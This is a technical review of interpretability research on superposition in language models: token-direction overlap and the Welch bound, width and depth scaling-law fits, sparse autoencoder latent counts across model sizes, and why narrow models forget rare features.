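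"Separation" here refers to the two parts of the vector, so better separation doesn't show that individual concepts overlap less with each other. The measures also describe the added module, not MLP neurons. Training directly rewards detection and separation, so it isn't surprising that larger models are better at both, as they are at predicting text.

The result fits the fixed-set account from the toy models, since the list of labelled concepts stays the same at every size. Guide Labs tentatively offers a similar explanation. Its technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, also describes models trained without the concept module to measure how much the module reduces performance. Those models have no labelled part to measure, so they can't show whether concepts would also become more separate as models grow in ordinary training.

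## How token directions overlap as width increases

Most of the studies so far looked at single neurons. Superposition should also show up in the residual stream, as overlap between the directions of different features, but nobody knows the directions of most features. Tokens are an exception, because a language model's output matrix contains one direction for each token. Liu and colleagues measured the overlaps between these directions in models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the width, and the models' loss fell at a similar rate.

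This measures only how much token directions overlap. The vocabulary is fixed, so the result can't show whether wider models represent more features of other kinds. Depth grew along with width in all four model families, and training data differed between them.

### Setting how many features the toy network keeps

The theory behind the test starts from the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses n features into m dimensions. Liu and colleagues use a version in which every feature counts equally in the loss but some are more common than others. The i-th most common feature is active with a probability pᵢ proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α makes the frequencies more uneven.

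They also add an adjustable form of weight decay, which changes the length of each feature's direction Wᵢ a little at every training step:

Wᵢ ← Wᵢ − ηγWᵢ, if γ is zero or positive

Wᵢ ← Wᵢ − ηγWᵢ(1/|Wᵢ| − 1), if γ is negative

Here η is the learning rate and |Wᵢ| is the length of the direction. A positive γ shrinks every direction. Training often lengthens the direction of a common feature again, but the direction of a rare feature shrinks to almost nothing, and the network no longer represents that feature. A negative γ pulls every direction towards length 1, so even rare features stay represented.

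When width and data are held fixed, a training setting determines whether the network represents about m features or all n of them.

### Loss from ignored features

With strong decay, the network keeps roughly the m most common features at right angles and ignores the rest. Liu and colleagues call this weak superposition, although in the ideal case there is no superposition at all. The kept features cause no error, and each ignored feature causes an error whenever it is active:

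L = c · Σ pᵢ, summed over all features ranked below m

where c is the average squared value of an active feature. If α is above 1 and the list is long, the sum is roughly proportional to m^−(α−1), the same formula as in the quantization model from the probing section. The improvement depends entirely on how quickly the features become rarer.

### Loss from overlapping directions

With negative weight decay, the network represents all n features in far fewer than n dimensions, which Liu and colleagues call strong superposition. The loss then comes from interference between features. If only feature j is active, with value v, reading feature i should give 0 but gives v(Wᵢ·Wⱼ), so the squared error is v²(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

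For random directions of length 1, the squared overlap (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² averages exactly 1/m. If we rotate the axes so that Wⱼ lies along the first one, the overlap is the first coordinate of Wᵢ. The squares of Wᵢ's m coordinates add up to 1, and they all have the same average because Wᵢ's direction is random, so each averages 1/m.

These errors would add up to a large total over thousands of absent features, but the ReLU and the learned offsets remove much of them. If they remove about the same share at every width, the loss falls as 1/m. Simulations match this prediction over a range of fairly even frequencies, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't solved the model rigorously.

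The prediction changes when frequencies are very uneven, because the network gives common features more room than rare ones. Directions that all overlap equally cause the least interference, and at most m(m + 1)/2 such directions fit into m dimensions. Liu and colleagues tentatively suggest that the loss then comes mainly from features ranked below about m²/2 in frequency. Replacing m with m²/2 in the earlier sum gives a loss proportional to m^(−2(α−1)), which falls faster than 1/m when α is above 1.5.

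| α | Weak superposition: loss left after doubling the width | Strong superposition: loss left after doubling the width |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 87% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 71% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |

In this toy model, packing density stays at about one feature per dimension as width increases under weak superposition. Under strong superposition, it falls as n/m because n is fixed.

Width, like weight decay, can move a network between the two regimes. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) finds a critical width in a toy model. Below it, the network represents only some of the features, and the loss depends weakly on width. Above it, the network represents all of them, and the loss falls in inverse proportion to width. The loss also grows in proportion to the number of features active at once below the critical width, and roughly with the square of that number above it. This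 makes sense if each active feature has some chance of being ignored below the critical width, and each pair of active features interferes above it.

Uneven frequencies delay the transition, according to Guo and colleagues. Frequencies in text are very uneven, so a language model could represent all its tokens while leaving out many rarer features.

### The smallest possible overlap

Training can push the directions only so far apart. The dot products of n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with n larger than m, form an n × n matrix when each direction is paired with every direction, including itself. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues add up to n. At most m of them can be nonzero, because the directions have only m dimensions. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which has a minimum of n²/m, reached when the m eigenvalues are equal.

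The diagonal contributes n to this total. Subtracting it and dividing by the n(n − 1) remaining entries gives a lower limit on the average squared overlap:

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

The largest squared overlap can't be below the average, so the largest overlap is at least the square root of this expression. This is the Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues trace to work from 1974. The triangle in the first section reaches the bound exactly. With n = 3 and m = 2, the expression equals 1/4, and every pair of arrows in the triangle has an overlap of size 1/2.

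GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens at every size. Its smallest version has a width of 768 and its largest a width of 1,600:

| | Width 768 | Width 1,600 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per dimension | 65 | 31 |
| Lowest possible average squared overlap | 0.001282 | 0.000605 |
| Average squared overlap of random directions | 0.001302 | 0.000625 |
| Lower limit on the largest overlap | 0.036 | 0.025 |

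The lowest possible average overlap is only 1.5% below the average for random directions at width 768, and 3% below it at width 1,600. Training can therefore barely reduce the average below the random level, although it could raise it much more by bunching the directions together.

An ideal arrangement and a random one have nearly the same average overlap but very different largest overlaps. Among the 1.26 billion pairs of tokens, random directions would have a largest overlap of about 0.22 at width 768, six times the Welch bound. The largest overlap in a language model is probably higher than in either arrangement, because tokens like "school" and "School" are useful in similar places and should have similar directions.

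These figures are consistent with the exponential packing described in the section on limits, which concerns how many directions fit when the permitted overlap is fixed. Here the number of directions is fixed, and the question is how small their overlaps can get.

### The test on language models

To predict the next token, a language model takes the dot product of the final residual stream vector with each row of the output matrix. Softmax then turns these scores into probabilities. Liu and colleagues studied the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia model families, treating each token as a feature and its row as that feature's direction.

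The researchers concluded from the lengths of the rows that the models represent every token, which would put the models in the strong superposition regime. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, but the researchers describe these data as quite noisy and didn't fit a line to them, so the 1/m trend is only approximate.

For the loss, they tested the models on four collections of text and fitted

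L = C/m^a + R

with the same C and a throughout. R is the part of the loss that doesn't depend on size, and each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection has its own value, so the fit has 18 parameters. The exponent a came out at 0.91 ± 0.04.

The estimated exponent depends on R more than the small margin suggests. Suppose that models of width 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 have losses of 3, 2.5 and 2.25. If R is 2, subtracting it leaves 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the exponent is 1. If R is 1.5, subtracting it leaves 1.5, 1 and 0.75, and the exponent averages 0.5. Testing more widths helps to estimate R, because the remaining loss follows a clean power law only when R is right, but most model families have only a few sizes.

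Liu and colleagues also derive an exponent from Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained to study how loss depends on model size and data. The number of parameters in those models grew as m^2.52, and the size-dependent part of the loss scaled as the number of parameters to the power of about −0.35. Multiplying the two exponents shows that this part of the loss fell as m^−α, with α = 0.88 ± 0.06.

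Weak superposition of tokens would give a much slower improvement with width. Token frequencies in text follow a power law with α close to 1, where the formula m^−(α−1) no longer applies, but we can add up the frequencies directly. With a vocabulary of 50,257 and α = 1, tokens outside the 768 most common make up about 37% of all text, and those outside the 1,600 most common make up about 30%. This gives an effective exponent of 0.26 between widths of 768 and 1,600. Even between widths of 4,096 and 8,192, the exponent would be only 0.47, so the observed 0.9 is good evidence against this version of weak superposition.

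It is weaker evidence against weak superposition in general, because the features that limit a model's loss may not be tokens. If the frequencies of facts and skills had α = 2, and a model represented only the m most common ones, its loss would also fall as 1/m. *Neural Scaling Universality* describes this as the mainstream view, in which power laws in the loss come from power laws in the data. The quantization model is one example.

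### What overlap can and cannot show about density

The fall from 65 to 31 tokens per dimension in GPT-2 follows directly from the vocabulary size and widths its designers chose.

The measured overlap between tokens falls as width increases, but it doesn't measure how crowded the residual stream is, because the average squared overlap hardly depends on the number of directions. If the vocabulary doubled to 100,514 tokens at width 768, the lowest possible average would rise by less than 1%, from 0.001282 to 0.001292. With ten million directions, it would be 0.001302. A model with 65 features per dimension and one with 13,000 could therefore have almost the same average overlap.

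The 1/m account doesn't require a fixed number of features, even though the toy model has one. If a model has many more features than dimensions and spreads them evenly, their average squared overlap will be close to 1/m, whether or not wider models represent more features. Liu and colleagues say that the vocabulary may be only a lower bound on the number of features.

Interference also depends on how many features are active at the same time. When k other features are active with values of about 1, and their overlaps with the feature being read are independent, the average squared interference in a model of width m is about k/m. With k = 20, this is 0.026 at width 768 and 0.0125 at width 1,600. But if the wider model has 42 other features active instead of 20, its interference is 0.026 again, even though the average squared overlap between pairs has roughly halved. To find out which happens,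 we would need to count active features of all kinds, and the output matrix contains only tokens.

### Tokens as stand-ins for features

Liu and colleagues treat tokens as features, which they call a naive mapping. The toy network has to reproduce every feature in its input, whereas a language model predicts a single next token from a long passage. The language model's final vector doesn't need to be a sum of token directions to make that prediction. The toy network also removes interference with a ReLU and offsets, while a language model uses softmax. Liu and colleagues report that this difference doesn't change how the loss scales.

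Shi and colleagues accept that the measurements support one interpretation of the output matrix, but not that they identify why loss falls with width in the rest of the network. The evidence so far is that two exponents match. Shi and colleagues suggest changing the width or the feature statistics and testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes.

Random directions also have an average squared overlap of about 1/m, so the output matrix, which starts out random, has this value before training begins. Finding the same value afterwards shows only that training didn't bunch the directions together very much. Liu and colleagues do see signs of further structure in the toy model, where many directions approach an equal-overlap arrangement. The average squared overlap can't show whether this also happens in language models, because it is nearly the same for random and equal-overlap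 arrangements.

Trained token vectors can also be clearly non-random. *LLaCO* (2026) measures the input embeddings of eight pretrained models, which are the vectors that tokens start from at the bottom of the network. The average overlap between two tokens ranged from 0.016 to 0.030, whereas random directions would average about zero because positive and negative overlaps cancel. One of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, has a width of 4,096, at which random directions have an average squared overlap of 0.00024. Even the lowest average overlap, 0.016, implies an average squared overlap of at least 0.00026. The vectors' tendency to point in a common direction therefore adds more squared overlap than random directions would have in total.

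This finding doesn't contradict the result for output matrices. Some models use one matrix for both input and output, and others learn two. In models with two, *Representational Capacity* (2026) finds that a token's input and output vectors are nearly at right angles, and that overlaps among input vectors are distributed differently from overlaps among output vectors. Still, the finding is a reason to be cautious about assuming that directions are evenly spread throughout a network.

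Some overlap is harmless. If every row of the output matrix contains the same extra vector, every token's score rises by the same amount and the predicted probabilities don't change. Average overlap can therefore overstate the interference that affects the loss.

### Separating width from depth

Parameters grow roughly as m² times the number of layers, so the m^2.52 growth in Chinchilla means the number of layers grew as m^0.52. Each doubling of width came with about 43% more layers, and an exponent fitted to width alone includes any effect of those extra layers.

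Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, separate the two. They fit about 200 Chinchilla data points with one term for width, one for the number of layers ℓ and one for the number of training tokens D:

L = c₁/m^a + c₂/ℓ^b + c₃/D^d + L₀

The width exponent was 0.98 ± 0.08 and the depth exponent 1.2 ± 0.3. The fitted loss differed from the actual loss by 0.4% on average. This is the best evidence so far that the effect of width alone is about 1/m, although Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues proposed the form of the equation instead of deriving it. They also say that most openly available model families don't vary width and depth enough to fit all seven parameters.

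The fit may also explain why the earlier exponents were a little below 1. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, width accounts for twice as much of the loss as depth at the best model shape. If both terms have an exponent of 1 and layers grow as m^0.52, a fit to width alone would give an exponent of about 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.52 = 0.84, close to the 0.88 from Chinchilla.

The six largest Pythia models provide weaker evidence. *Neural Scaling Universality* fits the same kind of equation to them, with both exponents fixed at 1 in advance. The fit is good, but the equation still has three free parameters for only six models, and the paper calls its width and depth results less conclusive than its results for training time.

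Even if loss fell exactly as 1/m with width, superposition wouldn't have to be the cause. Liu and colleagues point out that many neurons working on the same task can average out each other's errors, which also makes loss fall as 1/m. This happens in the opposite situation from superposition, when a model has more neurons than its features need. The exponent is the same in both cases, so the argument for superposition depends on the separate evidence that models have many more features than dimensions.

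### Gradient superposition and the best model shape

When the number of parameters is fixed, making a model wider leaves fewer parameters for layers. So even if loss falls as 1/m, the widest possible model may not be the best. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies this trade-off using what it calls gradient superposition, which, despite its name, doesn't count features or measure the overlap between their directions.

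It measures how a trained model's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. Let Gᵢⱼ be the average dot product between the output change from nudging input i and the output change from nudging input j. The measure F is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries of G. Take a model with two inputs and two outputs:

| Output change from input 1 | Output change from input 2 | F |
|---|---|---|
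| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.4 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 5.7 |

F is higher when the two responses overlap, as in the second row. It is higher still in the third row, where the responses are stronger but don't overlap. Sun and colleagues rescale their language models' outputs to reduce the effect of overall strength, but F still combines strength and overlap.

In the toy autoencoder, G depends directly on the overlaps between feature directions, which links it to ordinary superposition. In a deep network, G also depends on everything the layers compute, so a change in F doesn't necessarily mean that features are stored differently.

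Sun and colleagues trained small transformers of 152 shapes at twelve sizes, from 0.3 million to 50 million parameters. The models read text one byte at a time, so their vocabulary has only 256 entries. At each of the five sizes from 10 million parameters up, shapes with lower loss also had lower F, with a correlation of at least 0.95. At 1 million and 1.6 million parameters, the correlations were weak and negative (−0.19 and −0.06).

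The finding about shape is based only on loss. The best model had six layers at 0.3 million parameters, 20 at 10 million and 40 at 50 million. In a curve fitted to all the shapes, the best depth grows as parameter count to the power of 0.46, and the best width as parameter count to the power of 0.27. Depth should therefore grow faster than width, at least for these models and this training method.

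*Neural Scaling Universality* instead concludes from its 1/m and 1/ℓ terms that width and depth should grow at the same rate. For Chinchilla, it estimates that the best ratio is about 64 dimensions per layer.

| When parameters grow 100-fold | Best width grows | Best depth grows |
|---|---|---|
| *Neural Scaling Universality* | 4.6 times | 4.6 times |
| Sun and colleagues | 3.5 times | 8.3 times |

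The difference could be due to size, since the 1/m and 1/ℓ terms are expected to hold only for large, well-trained models. The best ratio is also hard to locate, because *Neural Scaling Universality* estimates that any ratio between about 20 and 180 adds less than 5% to the part of the loss that a better model could remove. Sun and colleagues say they don't offer a rule for training large models. Their deeper models may also have benefited from using more computation than the wider ones with the same number of parameters.

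They also do not show that a lower F causes a lower loss. Along the sequence of best models, size alone predicts the loss better than F does. In their toy autoencoder, F fell along with the loss as the training set grew very large, but this need not mean that the network learned to store its features with less interference. A predictor that ignores its input and always gives the average answer has an F of zero, and its loss was slightly lower than the trained network's (0.992 against 0.993).

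## Sparse autoencoders trained on models of different sizes

For features other than tokens, researchers have to estimate the directions from a model's activations, usually with a sparse autoencoder. If larger models pack more features into each dimension, their autoencoders should need more directions per dimension to describe the activations equally well. In the best-known study of this, larger models needed more directions in total. It is much less clear whether they need more per dimension, and width and depth vary together in nearly all the comparisons.

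### A dictionary whose size is set in advance

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector x of length m from the residual stream and computes n numbers from it, where n is usually many times m. The common TopK version keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. It then multiplies each remaining number by its own direction in the dictionary and adds the results to approximate x. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to minimise the squared error of this approximation over many tokens of text. Researchers call the n units latents rather than features because a unit need not correspond to a feature of the model. They choose n and k before training, so the size of the dictionary is not a finding about the model.

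Two recent collections of autoencoders show how much the chosen number of latents affects apparent density. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses 16 latents per dimension for every Qwen model that isn't a mixture of experts, from 1.7 to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses the same set of sizes, from about 16,000 to a million latents, for every Gemma 3 model from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. If we divided latents by width, density would look constant in Qwen and would fall with model size in Gemma, but only because of how many latents the two teams chose to use.

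The error doesn't indicate a natural size either. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) plots error against the number of active latents and finds no bend in the curve, which it treats as some evidence against a single correct decomposition. With unlimited latents, an autoencoder could reconstruct every activation perfectly using one latent at a time, by having a latent for every possible direction, but that dictionary would be useless for finding features.

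A fairer approach is to fix the error and compare how many latents different models need to reach it.

### Larger models need more latents

In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup, up to GPT-4 itself. They used activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through each model. They rescaled every activation to the same length and divided the reconstruction error by the error of always guessing the average activation. This normalized error is 0 for perfect reconstruction and 1 for always guessing the average.

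With k fixed at 32, larger models needed more latents to reach the same normalized error. The error also fell more slowly as the dictionary grew, so there is no single answer to how many more latents a larger model needs. Here is an invented example in which the error is n^(−0.20) for a small model and n^(−0.16) for a large one:

| Target error | Latents for the small model | Latents for the large model | Ratio |
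|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3,100 | 23,000 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 1.8 million | 18 |

If the large model were ten times as wide, it would need fewer latents per dimension than the small one at the first target and more at the second. Gao and colleagues label the models by training compute, not width, so their comparison supports a claim about total latents but not about latents per dimension.

They also fitted a formula for how the error on GPT-4 depends on n and k. For two values of k it works out to:

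k = 32: error = 0.20 + 1.49 / n^0.163

k = 128: error = 0.18 + 2.14 / n^0.221

Increasing the dictionary size cannot reduce the error below the first term. Halving the rest of the error takes about 70 times as many latents at k = 32 and about 23 times as many at k = 128. Small differences in error between models therefore correspond to very large differences in the number of latents.

The formula also suggests an explanation other than packing density. Error falls more slowly with dictionary size when k is small. If a larger model has more features active on each token, a limit of 32 latents restricts it more than it restricts a small model. That alone could give the larger model a higher error and a worse exponent, even if it had no more features per dimension.

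A wider model would need more latents even if its activations contained no features. If the activations pointed in random directions and the autoencoder could use only one latent at a time, the best match among n random directions would explain roughly 2 ln(n)/m of an activation's squared length, where m is the model's width. Keeping that fraction constant when the width doubles requires squaring n, so a dictionary of 131,072 latents would have to grow to about 17 billion. Real activations are far from random, but Gao and colleagues suspect that they contain some unstructured noise, and adding latents reduces the error from such noise very slowly.

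Comparisons that use different recipes can show the opposite trend. *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025) compares three ready-made autoencoders, for Pythia 70M, GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and finds lower error for larger models. But latents were active over 100 times as often in the Gemma autoencoder as in the Pythia one, and the paper attributes the trend to this difference in sparsity.

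### Latents per dimension at equal error

In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) come closer to a comparison per dimension. For each token, their autoencoder picks the middle layer that matters most for predicting the next token, and it learns one dictionary for all the activations it picks. They used eight latents per dimension for four models and raised k in proportion to width within each model family, which avoids the problem of a fixed k.

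| Model | Width (m) | Layers | Active latents (k) | Normalized error | Interpretable latents per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 896 | 24 | 32 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3,584 | 28 | 128 | 0.21 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 16 | 64 | 0.24 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 32 | 128 | 0.30 | 3.4 |

In both families, the larger model has a higher error when both models have eight latents per dimension, so it would need more than eight to match the smaller one. The Qwen pair is especially useful because the width quadruples while the number of layers rises by only a sixth.

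We can estimate how many more latents the larger models would need by applying the GPT-4 curve for k = 128. For Llama 8B to match the 1B model, its error has to fall from 0.30 to 0.24. If the error has no floor, this takes 2.7 times as many latents, or about 22 per dimension instead of eight. If the floor is the same as GPT-4's, the part of the error above the floor has to halve, which takes about 20 times as many latents, or 165 per dimension. Qwen 7B would need about 21 latents per dimension without a floor, but with GPT-4's floor, no dictionary would be large enough.

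These figures are only illustrative, because the curve comes from a different model and Zeng and colleagues normalize the error differently. But they show that "more latents per dimension" could mean three or twenty times as many, depending on a floor that nobody has measured for these models.

Part of the higher error may also come from the training setup. All four autoencoders trained on about 100 million tokens, but larger dictionaries need more data to converge. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed grows roughly as the number of latents to the power of 0.6 or 0.65. By that rule, the Qwen 7B dictionary, which has four times as many latents as the 0.5B one, would need about 2.4 times as many tokens. The Llama 8B dictionary also has to cover 17 layers, compared with nine for the 1B model.

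The rising density in the last column of the table may partly reflect the size of the dictionaries, which grew from 7,168 latents in the smallest model to 32,768 in the largest, leaving more latents to count. This weakens Zeng and colleagues' conclusion, based on their counts of interpretable latents, that larger models "genuinely contain more decomposable factors". The type of autoencoder also matters at least as much as the model. On Llama 1B, ordinary autoencoders trained on a single layer yielded only 2,700 to 3,100 interpretable latents, compared with 5,319 for the multi-layer version. This difference is larger than the difference in density between the two Llama models. The count of 433 interpretable latents in Qwen 0.5B is also hard to trust, because 99.9% of that dictionary was in use.

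*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) trains one autoencoder on all the layers of a model at once. With the default settings, these autoencoders left about the same share of variance unexplained across Pythia sizes, unlike in studies where error rises with size.

### Untrained models and the limits of normalized error

The reconstruction error may not reflect features that the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 64 latents per dimension and k = 32 on Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B parameters, and on versions of these models with random weights. In many settings, the autoencoders reconstructed the random models' activations about as well as the trained models'. Automatic explanations of the latents also improved with model size in both cases,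 so that improvement can't be due to what larger models learn.

Random models still have features in a sense, because each token starts from its own vector and random layers preserve much of that structure. Heap and colleagues found that latents in random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while latents in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. The error doesn't capture this difference. A trend in the number of latents per dimension would be more convincing if it disappeared in random models of the same sizes.

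The normalization causes a separate problem. Dividing by the total variance is necessary, because activations in different models can have very different lengths. But a single direction can account for most of that variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures this in Pythia 160M:

| | Share of variance in the largest component | Normalized error if the autoencoder captures only that component |
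|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 10% | 0.90 |
| Layer 4 | 93% | 0.07 |
| Any layer before training | 4% to 5% | About 0.95 |

At layer 4, an autoencoder could therefore miss all the other directions and still have an error of 0.07. Autoencoders with the same normalized error on two models may leave very different amounts of detail unexplained. This also weakens the comparison with random models, since a trained model can have a low error for a reason that doesn't apply to a random one.

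To handle these extreme activations, Gao and colleagues rescale every activation to the same length, while *Qwen-Scope* leaves out those with extremely large norms. It reports that these were most common in Qwen3 1.7B and 8B, so their effect may depend more on model family than on size.

### Estimating the number of effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a measure that depends less directly on dictionary size. They add up how strongly each latent activates over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives latent i a share pᵢ. The effective number of features is then

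F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

and the packing density is F divided by the number of neurons or dimensions. Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, F is 2.6.

Dictionary size still matters, but how much depends on the training penalty that keeps latents inactive. In a small network trained on an artificial task, F levelled off as the dictionary grew from half the layer's width to 16 times that width, if the penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty, F kept rising. Bereska and colleagues attribute this rise to feature splitting, caused here by a larger dictionary instead of a larger model. They conclude that absolute counts aren't reliable, but comparisons between networks are valid if the autoencoders have identical settings.

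One of their experiments does vary width, in small transformers that reverse a sequence. A version with 45 dimensions had about 12 effective features, or 0.3 per dimension. As the researchers compressed it into fewer dimensions, this ratio rose to 1. With further compression, performance fell and the ratio did not rise above 1. This matches the fixed-set account from the toy models, but the features in this task are not sparse, so we wouldn't expect superposition anyway. The only pretrained language model they measured is Pythia 70M, so their results can't show a trend with size for ordinary language models.

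The measure would also be poor at detecting a long tail of rare features. Suppose a small model has 1,000 equally active features, so F is 1,000. A larger model has the same 1,000 plus 100,000 rare ones that together account for 1% of total activation. F rises only to about 1,100, although the larger model represents 101 times as many features. If scale mostly adds rare features, F per dimension could fall while the true packing density rises.

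### Richer content or tighter packing

A larger model might need more latents because its features are more complicated, not because it has more features. A feature that takes many values, such as the year a story is set in, could need dozens of latents.

Two recent papers suggest that the content does change. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains autoencoders that learn how long each latent tends to stay active across a text. It uses 16,384 latents for each of ten models, including seven Pythia models from 160M to 12B. Latents generally persisted for longer in larger models, and within Pythia the rank correlation between model size and median persistence was 0.89. The paper suggests that larger models keep track of more long-range context. However, because the dictionary size is fixed, Pythia 160M gets about 21 latents per dimension and Pythia 12B gets only 3. Having fewer latents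 per dimension might favour broad, long-lasting topics over brief details, which would produce the same trend.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) instead counts the latents that respond to only one token. Their share falls to about a third of its previous value with every tenfold increase in parameters. The paper also varies dictionary size on GPT-2 small, which allows a partial check on whether dictionary size explains this decline. Increasing the dictionary from four latents per dimension to 32 raised the share from 0.8% to 1.5%. At that rate, a dictionary would have to be about 50 times larger to cancel the effect of a tenfold larger model, so differences in dictionary size probably don't explain the whole decline. Because the vocabulary is fixed, most of the extra latents in a larger model seem to respond to something other than a single token.

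## Why narrow models lose rare features during training

The autoencoder results suggest that larger models represent features that smaller ones lack, but don't explain why smaller models fail to learn them from the same text. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue that a narrow model learns something from a rare example but loses it before the next one arrives. They test this in a synthetic network where only the width varies, and then in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Their experiments measure which features a model represents, not how many it represents per dimension.

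Under the Chinchilla scaling law, more data can make up for only a limited difference in model size. The law divides avoidable loss into a size term, which falls with the number of parameters to the power of 0.34, and a data term, which falls with the number of training tokens to the power of 0.28. Unlimited data removes only the data term. If a model has the best balance of size and data for its computing budget, its data term is about 1.2 times its size term, so its avoidable loss is about 2.2 times its size term. A model with less than about a tenth as many parameters has a size term larger than that total, so it could not match the larger model's loss even with unlimited data. This assumes that the formula still holds in that case, which Huang and colleagues don't take for granted.

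### Ranking features by utility

The synthetic network solves a mixture of regression tasks. Its input is a list of 1,024 random numbers, and each task has its own set of outputs. A shared linear encoder compresses the input to m numbers, and a separate linear decoder for each task computes the outputs from them. The network is given the task that each example belongs to.

Each feature is one direction in the input, and all the features are at right angles to each other. A feature's strength λ is the error that its task suffers if the encoder drops it. Multiplying this by the task's frequency π gives the feature's utility:

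u = πλ

A feature's utility is how much the average loss rises without it. Every feature takes up one dimension, so the best encoder with m dimensions keeps the m features with the highest utility.

Suppose there are two tasks, with frequencies of 0.95 and 0.05, and the j-th feature of each has strength 1/j². The common task's features have utilities of 0.95, 0.238, 0.106, 0.059, 0.038 and so on, while the rare task's have utilities of 0.05, 0.0125 and so on. The common task's features take the first four places, so the rare task's first feature gets a place only if the width is at least 5.

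| Width (m) | Common features kept | Rare features kept | Common task: error left | Rare task: error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 13% | 100% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 13% | 39% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 7% | 24% |
| 16 | 13 | 3 | 5% | 17% |

Adding one dimension removes three-fifths of the rare task's error. At large widths, the rare task makes up only 5% of the examples but gets about 19% of the dimensions, because representing its strongest features lowers the overall loss more than representing the common task's weakest ones.

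In the quantization model, networks also learn the most useful pieces first, but the order depends only on frequency. Here a task's complexity matters too, because a task that spreads its signal over many weak features needs more width than an equally common task with a few strong ones.

Huang and colleagues tested the ranking with 32 tasks that had one feature each. The k-th most common task should need a width of k, and it did, to within the spacing of the widths they tried. In a version with many features per task, they trained models of six widths for a million steps, ten times longer than usual. On tasks the models hadn't learned by the usual stopping point, they still did no better than guessing the average.

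### Why this encoder never uses superposition

The encoder could point one of its dimensions halfway between two features. It would then capture half of each, giving a total utility equal to the average of the two. This is never better than using the whole dimension for the more useful feature, whose utility is at least that average.

Features can usefully share a dimension in the toy network of Elhage and colleagues because they are usually zero and the network has a ReLU. Adding a ReLU to the decoders in the synthetic network wouldn't make sharing useful. All 1,024 inputs vary on every example, so two features in the same dimension would interfere every time. A "rare" feature also varies every time, but the network rarely needs it. The inputs are also normally distributed, so no decoder can do better than a linear one.

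The synthetic network therefore represents one feature per dimension at every width, as in Liu and colleagues' "weak superposition". It explains which features a wider model adds, but it can't show whether wider models pack features more tightly. Unlike this encoder, a language model can give a rare feature part of a dimension, so it might represent the feature at a much smaller width than the utility ranking suggests.

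### Forgetting between rare examples

The ranking describes the best encoder, not how training finds it. Each training step adjusts the weights using the gradient, which measures how the loss changes as each weight changes. Huang and colleagues prove that the size of the gradient from the common tasks has an upper limit, which depends on how much of those tasks the encoder fails to capture. In the example above, widening an encoder devoted to the common task from 4 dimensions to 40 cuts the uncaptured part to about a ninth and the limit to about a third.

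That limit doesn't fully explain forgetting, because a narrow encoder that has settled on the four best common features also has a common-task gradient of zero. The difference between narrow and wide encoders appears after a rare example disturbs them.

Suppose the rare example tilts the encoder's weakest common direction slightly towards a rare feature. Every later step on the common task tilts it back. For an encoder with one dimension and features of strength 1, Huang and colleagues show that a small tilt θ shrinks over G common steps to about

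θ · e^(−2ηG)

where η is the learning rate. If the common feature has strength λ instead, the exponent becomes −2ηλG. With η = 0.01 and 1,000 common steps between rare examples, the two encoders keep very different amounts:

| Width (m) | Strength of weakest common feature | Tilt left after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/16 | 29% |
| 40 | 1/1,600 | 99% |

When the next rare example appears, the narrow encoder has to learn the feature almost from scratch, while the wide one builds on what it has already learned.

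To test this, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for between 64 and 1,280 steps, then put all the missed examples into one batch. This kept the task's overall frequency the same for every gap. A task that makes up 0.06% of the data would normally appear about 390 times in 1,280 batches of 512 examples, so after the longest gap, the single batch contained about 390 examples of it.

Longer gaps between injections of the rare task left less of it in the encoder at every width by the end of training, but the decline was much steeper in narrow encoders. With the longest gap, narrow encoders learned some of the rare task at each injection and lost nearly all of it before the next, while wide encoders kept enough to build on. The common tasks barely changed.

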